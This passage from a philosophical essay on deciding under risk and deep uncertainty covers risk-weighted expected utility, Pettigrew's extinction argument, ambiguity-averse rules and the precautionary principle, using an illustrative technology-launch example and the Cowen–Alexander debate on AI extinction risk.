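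Squaring the probabilities removes the conflict. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. Then B scores 1 against 0.990 for A, and C scores 0.020 against 0.012 for D. In the first pair, a prize on ticket 100 raises the chance of winning something from 99 to 100 percent, which adds 0.0199 to the weight on winning. In the second pair, it raises the chance from 10 to 11 percent, which adds only 0.0021. People who find the Allais preferences reasonable often say that certainty has extra value, and squaring the probabilities is one way to make that idea precise.

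The main objection comes from the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms on which Leonard Savage built expected utility theory. Under this principle, a case in which two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C. Buchak has to reject the principle because in her theory the importance of a ticket depends on how its prize ranks among the others. Her critics can reply that the organisers will draw only one ticket, and a prize on ticket 12 doesn't benefit a person who holds ticket 100.

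One can also keep the principle and explain the preferences by regret. Someone who turns down a certain million and ends up with nothing may feel much worse than someone who was probably going to get nothing anyway, and her utilities can include that feeling. Mogensen notes that this suggestion goes back to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. It may well be right about lotteries, but it does not support extra caution about extinction, because nobody would be left to feel regret.

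### Choices over time

People who break the sure-thing principle can also make choices that together are certain to leave them worse off. Suppose that on Monday Sheila chooses between seeing 49 species for certain and a gamble that shows her 100 if the migration has not started. On Tuesday she chooses between another 49 for certain and a gamble that shows her 100 if it has. If she considers each choice alone, she takes the certain 49 both times and sees 98 species. The two gambles together would have shown her 100, whether or not the migration had started.

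Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows on Monday what she will face on Tuesday, she can predict what she would do after each choice. She sees that she is really choosing between 98 and 100, and takes both gambles. If she doesn't know, her loss is no stranger than that of an expected utility maximiser who makes a bet, learns something new and then makes a second bet that, combined with the first, guarantees a loss.

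The reply works for Sheila, but planning ahead has a drawback in other cases. Suppose the lottery organisers offer a choice between A and B, and will first announce whether the winning ticket is above 89. If it is, the remaining choice is between a certain million, worth 1, and a 10-in-11 chance of five million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Someone who squares probabilities will then take the gamble, though beforehand she preferred B. Knowing this about herself, she would pay a little to be made to choose before the announcement, and so avoid free information.

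Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, found that such a person may also refuse to wait for a useful new ability. In their example, our planet and a neighbouring one have a 70 percent chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each. Otherwise both become dystopias, worth −100 each. For someone who squares probabilities, each planet scores −2, so she would rather have it empty, at 0. She can end civilisation here now, or she can wait, which would still let her end it here and give her an even chance of also being able to prevent it on the other planet. Acting now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting scores lower because the chance of two empty planets reduces the weight on utopia from 0.49 to 0.12, but the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.28.

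This result is awkward for anyone using Buchak's theory to defend delay, since people wait in the hope of getting news and new options. The problem does not arise with a free and perfect test, because acting on its result is never worse than acting without it, whichever possibility turns out to be true, but real tests are rarely free or perfect.

### The four options again

In the launch example, success was worth 100 (95 after a delay), the status quo was worth 10, and catastrophe, which had a 10 percent chance, was worth 0. With the risk function p^k, launching scores 100 × 0.9^k. Wait and learn scores 10 + 85 × 0.9^k, and wait and repair, which halves the risk, scores 95 × 0.95^k.

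| k | Weight on catastrophe after a launch | Launch | Forgo | Wait and learn | Wait and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 10% | 90 | 10 | 86.5 | 90.25 |
| 2 | 19% | 81 | 10 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| 2.6 | 24% | 76.0 | 10 | 74.6 | 83.1 |
| 4 | 34% | 65.6 | 10 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| 22 | 90% | 9.8 | 10 | 18.4 | 30.7 |

Even mild caution makes repair clearly the best option. Its lead over an immediate launch grows from a quarter of a point at k = 1 to nearly five points at k = 2. The weaker repair, which cut the risk only to 6 percent, also becomes worth the delay once k exceeds about 1.2. Wait and learn becomes better than launching just below k = 4. A ban becomes better than launching only when k reaches about 22, where the planner gives 90 percent of the weight to an outcome with a 10 percent probability.

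A ban never ranks above wait and learn, whatever the value of k, because waiting for the test yields 95 or 10 and a ban yields 10 either way. Aversion to bad outcomes is therefore a reason to repair the technology long before it is a reason to ban it.

These thresholds depend on the value of the status quo, as the earlier ranking did. If the status quo is worth 50, wait and learn ranks first at every k of 1 or more, and a ban beats launching once k exceeds 6.6. But if the status quo has its own 10 percent chance of catastrophe and is worth about 11 otherwise, launching beats a ban at every k, because a ban is just as likely to end in catastrophe and leads to a poorer world if it doesn't.

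### Choosing for other people

So far k has reflected the planner's own attitude to risk, but a launch would affect billions of people with different attitudes, most of whom will have no say in it. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that we should use a person's own attitude when choosing for her, if we know it. If we don't, we should assume the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have. A driver who finds that the back seat belts in her car are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to make them late by fixing the belts, even if they would all rather go without. Buchak admits that she cannot explain why complaints about too much risk should count for more than complaints about too little, but she thinks this is how people judge such cases.

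Nobody can ask future people about their attitudes to risk, so Buchak concludes that policies which mainly affect them should be very cautious. Suppose that unrestricted carbon emissions carry a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise give them 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1 percent, but otherwise gives them 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 against −100. With the weighting function p^k, limiting emissions ranks higher once k exceeds about 1.2.

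The limits win so easily partly because the possible loss is twenty times the possible gain, and partly because, as with a repair, people accept a moderate loss to make a disaster less likely. In the launch example, a ban gives up a gain nine times as large as the loss it prevents. Buchak intends her rule to replace the strong precautionary principle, which requires precautions whenever people cannot rule out serious harm. Under her rule, people also weigh what they would give up by taking those precautions.

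Buchak also limits how cautious the default can be. She speculates that a reasonable person might care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more than that, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6. She considers maximin, the rule of judging each option only by its worst outcome, unreasonable because it leaves no room for ambition. At k = 2.6, repair still ranks first in the launch example, and an immediate launch still narrowly beats wait and learn. Her default therefore calls for caution but falls well short of supporting bans in general. A planner with this k would prefer a ban to a launch only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 59 percent, compared with 90 percent under expected utility.

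### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

All of this treats extinction as the worst that can happen. A long future full of suffering would be worse. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses this possibility to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future for humanity. His argument runs as follows:

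1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, once we take some of its inputs from our own attitudes and the rest from morality.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. Morality supplies the utilities, which measure the total good in each possible future. The person choosing supplies her own probabilities and attitude to risk, provided they are reasonable.
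4. On present evidence, a moderately risk-averse person gets a higher score by hastening human extinction than by preventing it or doing nothing.

So hastening extinction is the right choice for such a person. In a stronger version of the argument, Pettigrew replaces the chooser's attitude to risk with the average attitude of everyone affected, weighted toward the more cautious. Since most people are risk-averse, he thinks the conclusion may then apply to everyone, including those who enjoy taking risks.

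He describes four futures to support the claim about present evidence. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, and a long future means a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time. The last column gives the weight of each future when k is 1.5.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 million |
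| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 15 in 100 million |

A donor can give to a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to a Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful, painless end and raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. Under expected utility, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy life-years, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. With k at 1.5, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so making both more likely by lowering the chance of extinction reduces the score. A k of 1.5 isn't extreme, since it would lead Sheila to accept 36 species for certain over an even chance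 of 100 or none.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds under large changes in the probability of extinction and in how much the donation achieves. It is less secure if the happy future contains goods, such as art and science, whose absence does not make the miserable future worse. If these goods made the happy future three times as good, the ranking would reverse at k = 1.5, though not at k = 1.6.

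The result also depends on the happy future being so improbable, because raising a tiny probability to a power above 1 makes it much smaller. If the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures were 10 percent and 0.1 percent, the happy one would still be a hundred times as likely, but hastening extinction would score higher only if k exceeded 3, which is beyond the limit Buchak suggests. With probabilities of 50 and 0.5 percent, k would have to be nearly 8. People who think humanity has a fair chance of flourishing can therefore reject Pettigrew's claim about the evidence, even if they are as cautious as Buchak allows.

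He does not recommend extinction. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about what to conclude, and he hopes that nobody will change their donations because of the paper. But his argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce variance in the long-run future, because an empty future has hardly any variance, whereas survival leaves room for both enormous happiness and enormous misery. People who say they want a less variable future probably want extinction and misery to be less likely, which is different from wanting a narrower range of outcomes.

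### Are there better ways to avoid misery?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the probability of misery equally, the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that humanity could end peacefully, because that would need everyone's cooperation. Realistic attempts to end it would probably involve violence such as war, and if some people survived, their long future might be worse than it would have been without the attempt.

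Pettigrew's comparison of the two charities still holds, but they are not the only options. His own calculations support this. If both charities also spend part of their money on making any surviving future better, a fairly small improvement puts the Happy Future Fund ahead at k = 1.5, but even a large one is not enough at k = 2.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

The stronger version of Pettigrew's argument also needs a reason to adopt other people's caution. He describes a mountaineer leading seven others on one rope. She has to decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section, and she knows that three of the eight would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, although the majority would go on. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler principle explains this, namely that people should not expose others to a serious risk of harm without their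 consent. It also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know the patient's general attitude to risk.

Mogensen asks what it would mean to respect the attitudes of a whole group. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the Allais preferences. Under one policy, Afryea faces gamble A from the lottery and Beom-seok faces D. Under the other, Afryea faces B and Beom-seok faces C. Both prefer the second policy. Yet whichever ticket is drawn, the two people receive the same pair of prizes under either policy, and at most the policies differ in who gets which. A planner who cares only about how good the outcomes are, not who receives them, must therefore be indifferent. If she respects the two people's attitudes, she will choose the policy they both prefer. To do that in general, she has to work out how good each policy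 is for each person, given that person's attitude, and then combine the results. Pettigrew instead averages the attitudes first and applies the average to total welfare. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), Jacob Nebel shows that Buchak's theory of distributive justice conflicts with unanimous preferences in a similar way.

Pettigrew answered Mogensen in a blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). He argues that utilitarianism specifies what to maximise but not which attitude to risk to take in pursuing it. On his view, utilitarians must justify their choice of attitude to the people affected, but need not justify the final decision in the same way. Mogensen replies that if producing good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, nothing requires a utilitarian to prefer one permissible attitude to another. If respect for persons does require it, that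 respect should also stop a utilitarian from overruling a preference that everyone affected shares. Mogensen seems right, since it would be odd to owe people a say in the method of choosing but not in a choice on which they all agree.

### People who might never exist

The method that Mogensen favours for a fixed group of people does not work when the decision changes who will exist. Calculating how good a gamble is for Afryea requires knowing how well off she would be in every outcome. If she is never born in some of them, she has no level of welfare there, not even zero, so her risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined. Some philosophers do assign zero welfare to people who never exist, but Mogensen finds this as hard to believe as the claim that such people have a height or a weight.

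He also considers evaluating each possible population separately, on the assumption that it will exist, and then applying the risk function to the results. This can penalise adding a person with a life worth living, even when nobody else's welfare changes. In his example, adding such a person to one outcome of a gamble lowers the gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a decision can also determine which attitudes to risk people will have. A woman might have to choose between having a child in her turbulent twenties and having a different child in her settled thirties. The first child would be very happy or very unhappy, with equal probability, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Since the cautious child's attitude favours the certain life and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble,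 respecting the attitude of whichever child she has would imply that she chose wrongly.

Mogensen's most natural way out is to apply the principle only to people who will exist whatever we choose. Buchak's default could then still justify caution about a launch that endangers people already alive. But over the long run, almost everyone's existence depends on earlier decisions, including whether and when to launch. A planner can still be cautious about the distant future, but she needs a reason other than respect for the attitudes of the people who will live in it.

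## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Buchak's theory still requires a probability for every outcome, and a planner facing an unprecedented technology may have none that she trusts. Suppose one expert tells her that a launch has a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, another says 95 percent, and she has no grounds for preferring either. She could take the average, 48 percent, but no evidence supports that figure over any other. She is in much the same position as someone betting on an urn with an undisclosed mix of red and black balls. When Ellsberg offered people a choice between that urn and one with 50 balls of each color, most bet on the second.

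Their choice makes sense if a person can take several probabilities seriously at once. Someone who thinks the unknown urn holds anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls might judge each bet by the least favourable number. A $100 bet on either colour is then worth $30, because there may be only 30 balls of that colour, while the same bet on the known urn is worth $50. This range of probabilities explains why they prefer the known urn for both colours, which no single probability can explain.

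### Three rules

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory on this idea, maxmin expected utility. The planner starts with a set of probability functions, each of which she regards as possible. For every act A, she finds the lowest expected utility that any function P in the set gives it, and she chooses the act whose lowest figure is highest:

choose A to maximise min_P EU_P(A)

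If the set contains only one probability function, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible function, the rule becomes maximin, as Stewart notes in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024).

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005, smooth ambiguity aversion. The planner gives each probability function a weight μ(P) for how plausible she finds it, and passes each expected utility through a concave function φ before averaging:

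V(A) = Σ μ(P) × φ(EU_P(A))

The bend in φ makes her dislike uncertainty about the probabilities, just as the bend in a utility function makes people dislike uncertainty about their income. If φ is a straight line, only the average probability matters. The more sharply φ bends, the closer she comes to maxmin. If she thinks 30 and 70 red balls equally plausible and φ is the logarithm, she values a bet on red the same as a certain $46.

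Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage, compares each act with what the planner could have had instead. For each probability function, the regret of an act is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best act available. She chooses the act whose greatest regret is smallest:

choose A to minimise max_P [max_B EU_P(B) − EU_P(A)]

Here B ranges over all available acts, including A. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a simpler form that compares outcomes without probabilities. Plain maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes, whereas calculating regret also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

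### The launch example with unknown odds

Suppose the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 to 95 percent, and the utilities are still 100 for success, 95 for success after a delay, 10 for the status quo and 0 for catastrophe. The comparison leaves out the wait-and-repair option because nobody this unsure of the risk could say how much repair would reduce it. If we assumed that repair halves the risk, whatever it is, that option would win under both maxmin and minimax regret.

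| Option | Expected utility at 1% | Expected utility at 95% | Greatest regret, launch or forgo only | Greatest regret, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 99 | 5 | 5 | 9.25 |
| Forgo | 10 | 10 | 89 | 89 |
| Wait and learn | 94.15 | 14.25 | – | 4.85 |

If the planner can only launch or forgo, the two rules conflict. Under maxmin she forgoes, because the lowest expected utility is 10 for forgoing and 5 for launching. Under minimax regret she launches, because the greatest regret is 5 for launching and 89 for forgoing. If she can also wait and learn, that is the best option under both rules. Its lowest expected utility is 14.25, and its greatest regret is 4.85, the expected utility lost to the delay if the technology is almost certainly safe.

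With smooth ambiguity aversion, whether she prefers launching to forgoing depends on φ. Suppose she gives equal weight to probabilities of 1 percent and 95 percent. If φ is the logarithm, launching is as good as getting 22 for certain, and she prefers it to forgoing. If φ(x) is −1/x, launching is only as good as getting 9.5 for certain, and she prefers forgoing. Waiting for the test is best in both cases.

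The agreement on waiting depends on a perfect test and a delay that loses little value. If the delay reduced the value of success to 90 instead of 95, a planner who minimises regret would launch at once. A maxmin planner would wait even if the delay reduced it to 11, because she considers only the 95 percent estimate of catastrophe, which makes success too unlikely for its value to matter much. She would wait even knowing that the chance of catastrophe might be 1 percent, in which case she would lose nearly nine-tenths of the expected value of launching at once.

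Under maxmin, the most pessimistic estimate in the set can also be enough to rule out an option. If the highest credible risk were 89 percent instead of 95, the lowest expected utility of launching would be 11, and she would prefer launching to forgoing. Her choice therefore depends on which experts she counts as credible, and maxmin doesn't specify how to decide that.

Minimax regret has a different weakness: adding an option that the planner would reject can change her choice between two others. Suppose A is worth 0 in a dangerous world and 7 in a safe one, while B is worth 5 and 3. The planner picks B because its greatest regret is 4 and A's is 5. Now add C, worth −1 and 10. B's greatest regret rises to 7, A's stays at 5 and C's is 6, so she switches from B to A. This is a serious drawback in a policy debate, where people argue about which options to consider.

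### Refusing free information

An ambiguity-averse planner may turn down free information. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, so launching has an expected utility of 90. Someone offers her a free, instant test of unknown accuracy, which may be perfect or no better than a coin toss.

If the test indicates danger, the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 10 to 100 percent. Launching might then be worth 0, so a maxmin planner forgoes the technology. If the test indicates safety, the chance is at most 10 percent and she launches. But she can see in advance that if the test is a coin toss, she will give up a good technology half the time for no reason, and her expected utility will be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50. She would rather launch without the test, and would even give up some utility to avoid it.

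If she can't avoid the test, her best plan is to launch whatever the result, which keeps her expected utility at 90. But she will abandon that plan if she sees a bad result. Someone with a single estimate of the test's accuracy doesn't have this problem, because she can use the result if it is informative and ignore it if it isn't. In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised objections of this kind against ambiguity aversion in general. One reply is that the planner should bind herself to her original plan. That seems incautious, because she would have to launch even if a test that may well be perfect found the technology dangerous.

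Waiting to learn looked so good in the launch example partly because a perfect test leaves no unknown probabilities. Real safety research is more like the test of unknown accuracy. Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that precaution has a better basis in risk avoidance, which her own theory describes. But as the Allais lottery showed, that theory can also lead people to refuse free information, so basing precaution on risk avoidance does not solve that problem.

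### The status quo has unknown odds too

The example also treated the status quo as a certain 10. Suppose instead, as before, that it is worth about 11.1 if it lasts and 0 if it ends in a catastrophe of its own. If nobody knows how likely that is, and it could be as high as 60 percent, forgoing has a lowest expected utility of about 4.4. That is below the 5 for launching, so a maxmin planner with only these two options would now launch. (Waiting for the test would still be best, at about 9, if one ignores the danger during the delay itself.)

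Aversion to ambiguity therefore favours whichever option has the better-known odds or the more tolerable worst case, whether or not that option is the status quo. People who use this aversion to defend a ban are assuming that the status quo is that option, whereas Bostrom assumes the opposite in his example of the heart patient. Some philosophers think we are clueless about the distant effects of almost everything we do. If they are right, no option has well-known odds.

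### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method that postpones the argument about probabilities. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions about whatever is uncertain. They look for the conditions under which the policy does badly, revise it, often by adding warning signs that would trigger a change of course, and run the simulations again. The decision-makers ask only afterwards whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about. Water agencies in the western United States have used this method to plan for drought.

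In the launch example, the analysts would report two thresholds. Launching is better than never launching unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 90 percent, and better than waiting for the test unless it exceeds one-third. Someone who puts the chance at 40 percent and someone who puts it at 95 percent can then agree to wait without settling their dispute. Someone who puts it at 10 percent would still prefer to launch, but can see that waiting would lower the expected value by only 3.5.

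The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends a simpler version, breakeven analysis, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If a technology will cost $500 million and bring benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, regulators have no reason to ban it, even if they can't say how likely any figure in that range is. Breakeven analysis stops working when the range of possible outcomes includes both enormous benefits and human extinction.

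Robust decision making has a similar limit. Engineers have models of river basins that they trust, but nobody has such a model of a world transformed by a new technology. Choosing which futures to simulate also implicitly assigns probabilities, since a policy that fails in 5 percent of the simulations will look safer than one that fails in half of them, whatever the real odds. The approach is most useful for designing policies that people can correct, and economists have used related reasoning to derive limits on how fast to adopt risky technologies. It is less useful for deciding whether to go ahead with a single irreversible launch.

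### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers wanted a rule for such cases because regulators had often ignored early warnings for lack of proof, as they did with asbestos. By the time the proof arrived, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. In response, the United Nations adopted Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration in 1992. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

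Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds the Rio wording close to a truism, because no sensible rule would demand full certainty before people take cost-effective measures. It rules out a bad argument for inaction but doesn't tell anyone what to do. It can still matter in law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that precaution in international law could oblige states to regulate AI while scientists still disagree about the danger. A 1998 statement from a conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, went further than Rio by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

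Sunstein's best-known objection is to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He writes that because there are risks on all sides, the principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between" (quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*). *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates this with climate change. A rule against any act that threatens health would forbid failing to cut emissions, which will probably kill many people, but it would also forbid cutting them, which might cause economic changes that harm many people. New technologies raise the same problem, since people may die because a technology is launched or because it isn't.

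*Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle* notes that supporters of the principle have tried to make it precise with both maximin and minimax regret, which can conflict. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate would do some harm to animals that drink the water. He scores that harm as −5 and the death of the lake as −12. Some scientists think the iron would save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die either way. The worst outcome is −17 for adding iron and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. The greatest regret is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case and favours maximin, but someone who wants to save the lake could just as well call adding iron a precaution.

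### Gardiner's narrower version

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends maximin only under certain conditions. He asks the reader to choose between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the $50 option. Drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, Gardiner proposes that people should avoid the worst case when four conditions hold:

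- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

There are usually no reliable probabilities for what an unprecedented technology will do. Alexander estimates a 33 percent chance of extinction from AI, and the median AI researcher in a survey he cites in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* estimates 5 to 10 percent. Neither estimate is based on a record of similar cases.

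Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but the minimum that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable, and people will disagree about whether it is. A healthy thirty-year-old may be content with the status quo, but someone dying of a disease that the technology might cure has little reason to be.

Whether the danger is realistic depends on the technology. For AI, many leading researchers and company heads signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their support makes the threat credible but doesn't establish its size. The promised benefits should meet the same standard, and the life expectancy of 1,400 years that Bostrom uses is at least as speculative as extinction.

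A technology with a huge upside fails the condition that the planner care little about further gains. A planner who values success at 100 and the status quo at 10 cares a great deal about the difference. Jones's model offers a partial exception. With γ = 2, even infinite wealth would raise people's annual utility by only a sixth, so a technology that just made comfortable people richer might meet the condition, though not one that also doubled their lifespans. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean instead that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On his reading, even a technology with a huge upside can meet the condition, but applying it then means assuming what opponents of a ban deny. Arguments that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin rest on the same assumption.

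Gardiner's test therefore gives little support to banning such a technology, but it can support a short delay. He thinks climate policy passes because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable. By the same reasoning, a delay that loses 5 out of 100 might pass even though a ban that loses 90 fails. Sunstein replies that a rule is trivial if it applies only when caution requires almost no sacrifice, and that real precautions, including those against climate change, seldom require so little. He also points out that two once-standard examples of where maximin should apply, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly dated.

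Others doubt that any such formula can work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) answers Gardiner with examples from navigation, where sailors rely on various careful practices that no single rule captures.

### Proportionality

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to answer Sunstein's objection by requiring precautions to be proportional, which means they must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

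A rule that bans any technology that could conceivably cause human extinction fails the test of consistency. The ban itself could conceivably lead to extinction, for instance by depriving people of the means to stop a pandemic, so the rule would forbid the ban too. Steel would keep the aim of preventing extinction and raise the standard of evidence just far enough to remove the contradiction. If the evidence for danger from the technology is better than the evidence for danger from going without it, the rule can still support precaution against the technology. Efficiency then favours waiting for a test over a permanent ban, if both prevent the catastrophe and waiting sacrifices less.

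This answers the charge of incoherence, but people applying the rule have to judge which danger has the better evidence. They already disagreed about that when they turned to the precautionary principle.

### The impossibility arguments

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, raised a more formal objection. He began with a version of the principle so weak that he thought every supporter would have to accept it. It says that if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, one should prefer the act whose fatal outcome is less likely, provided the difference is large enough. Peterson proved that even this version conflicts with other reasonable requirements, including the requirement that some increase in the risk of a fatal outcome can be exactly offset by better prospects if the fatal outcome doesn't occur.

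Steel objected that nobody can identify a benefit that exactly offsets an added risk when evidence is graded only as "strong" or "minimal" and outcomes only as "good" or "excellent". Stefánsson showed that the argument requires only that better prospects sometimes make up, or more than make up, for a small increase in risk. He observes that most people accept this about AI research, which they support for benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnoses even though it probably adds to the risk of catastrophe.

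For example, suppose a difference in risk matters only if it is at least 1 percentage point. Plan A has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Plan B has a 1.9 percent chance but enough extra benefit to be at least as good as A. Plan C has a 2.8 percent chance but enough further benefit to be at least as good as B. Since C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, transitivity implies that C is at least as good as A. But C is 1.8 points riskier than A, so the precautionary principle requires preferring A. Someone who accepts both the principle and the trade-offs must therefore give up transitivity.

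One way to avoid this problem is to replace the rule about differences with a fixed ceiling on risk. Suppose the ceiling is 5 percent and a regulator considers ten chemicals, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. She would approve each one on its own, but together they carry a risk of nearly 10 percent, which she would reject. Stefánsson argues that to prevent this, she would have to evaluate together all the chemicals that anyone will ever propose.

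The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, finds the same problem in AI, which companies release in many small steps. Each slightly more capable system adds little danger and brings real benefits, so a regulator who judges releases one by one may never have grounds to stop. If she judged the whole series together, the precautionary principle would probably call for caution. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge releases separately or together, and in practice a regulator may never face a single decision about the whole series. Vredenburgh expects politicians to think in the short term, as they have about climate change.

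Peterson himself responded by keeping the precautionary principle as a guide to belief. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* recounts his view that regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Critics reply that regulators who systematically discount good news will form a distorted view of the world.

Stewart proved that the conflict between precaution and trade-offs persists even if people cannot compare every pair of outcomes or say which of two events is more likely, so appealing to deep uncertainty does not avoid it. He suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in turn. The planner first keeps only the options that are best under at least one of the probabilities she takes seriously, and then uses maxmin to choose among them. In the launch example, she rejects a ban at the first step because waiting for the test is better at every risk from 1 to 95 percent.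 She keeps launching because it is best when the risk is below one-third, but then chooses waiting because its worst case is better. If waiting were impossible, the ban would pass the first step and she would choose it at the second. Stewart's rule is a sensible compromise, but like maxmin, it depends on which estimates count as credible.

### Radical uncertainty as a reason to go ahead

Cowen draws the opposite lesson from ignorance. In a March 2023 blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he conceded that the printing press helped bring about the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler as well as the scientific revolution, but argued that anyone replaying history would still want the press.

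Alexander calls this reasoning the safe uncertainty fallacy, and the name fits the passages in which Cowen treats extinction as one distant possibility among many. Cowen's better argument is that forecasts of doom are inherently biased, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments through which a society copes with change. He thinks people become gloomier the longer they reason about an open future. If he is right, they should trust such forecasts less. This argument relies on a claim about how people reason rather than an inference from ignorance.

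Cowen also claims that the long calm is ending with or without AI. If Americans hold back, he argues, they will face the upheaval anyway and may get nothing in return, whereas AI could help with other threats to human survival. On this view, the certain 10 in the launch example does not exist. A maxmin planner who believed this could consistently prefer to launch, as the case of the dangerous status quo showed. Cowen still supports research on making AI behave as intended and has funded some of it.

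Alexander's strongest point is that a decision needs an estimate, however rough. He suggests that Cowen may be relying on a base rate, since perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared without killing everyone. One could also count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a base rate close to 100 percent. Neither count is informative without a reason to think that AI resembles one group more than the other. He also recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, and who treated this as evidence that it didn't. He argues that calling extinction a "distant possibility" has a similar effect, because the phrase sounds like an estimate but could mean 1 percent or 33 percent.

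Alexander's reply doesn't address the stronger part of Cowen's case, the claim that the status quo is ending. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't make the dangers on each side equal. A war over Taiwan or the loss of American dominance could be terrible, but most such upheavals, unlike extinction, would leave survivors who could recover. The claim also doesn't rule out a delay of a few years, unless the delay itself is dangerous or a rival will use it to get ahead. Cowen thinks a rival will, because he expects China to build its own version if America waits and sees no prospect of an international agreement. His case against waiting therefore depends mainly on a forecast about Chinese and American politics, even though he also argues that nobody can predict the future.

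## When the possible gains and losses are enormous

So far a successful launch has been worth 100, ten times as much as the status quo. People who expect a technology to end disease or carry civilisation to other planets would put the value much higher, and so would people who fear that the technology will prevent such a future. Both groups use the size of the stakes to support their position. To compare their arguments, let success be worth V, and keep the status quo at 10 and catastrophe at 0.

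If the chance of catastrophe is p, launching has an expected utility of (1 − p)V. This is better than forgoing the technology if p is below 1 − 10/V, which is 90 percent when V is 100 and 99.999 percent when V is a million. Someone who maximises expected utility, and whose utility rises in proportion to the benefits, will therefore accept almost any risk of catastrophe rather than give up a sufficiently valuable technology for good.

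The size of V matters much less to the choice between launching now and launching later. Suppose that a delay loses 5 percent of V and halves the risk. Waiting is better if

0.95V × (1 − p/2) > V × (1 − p)

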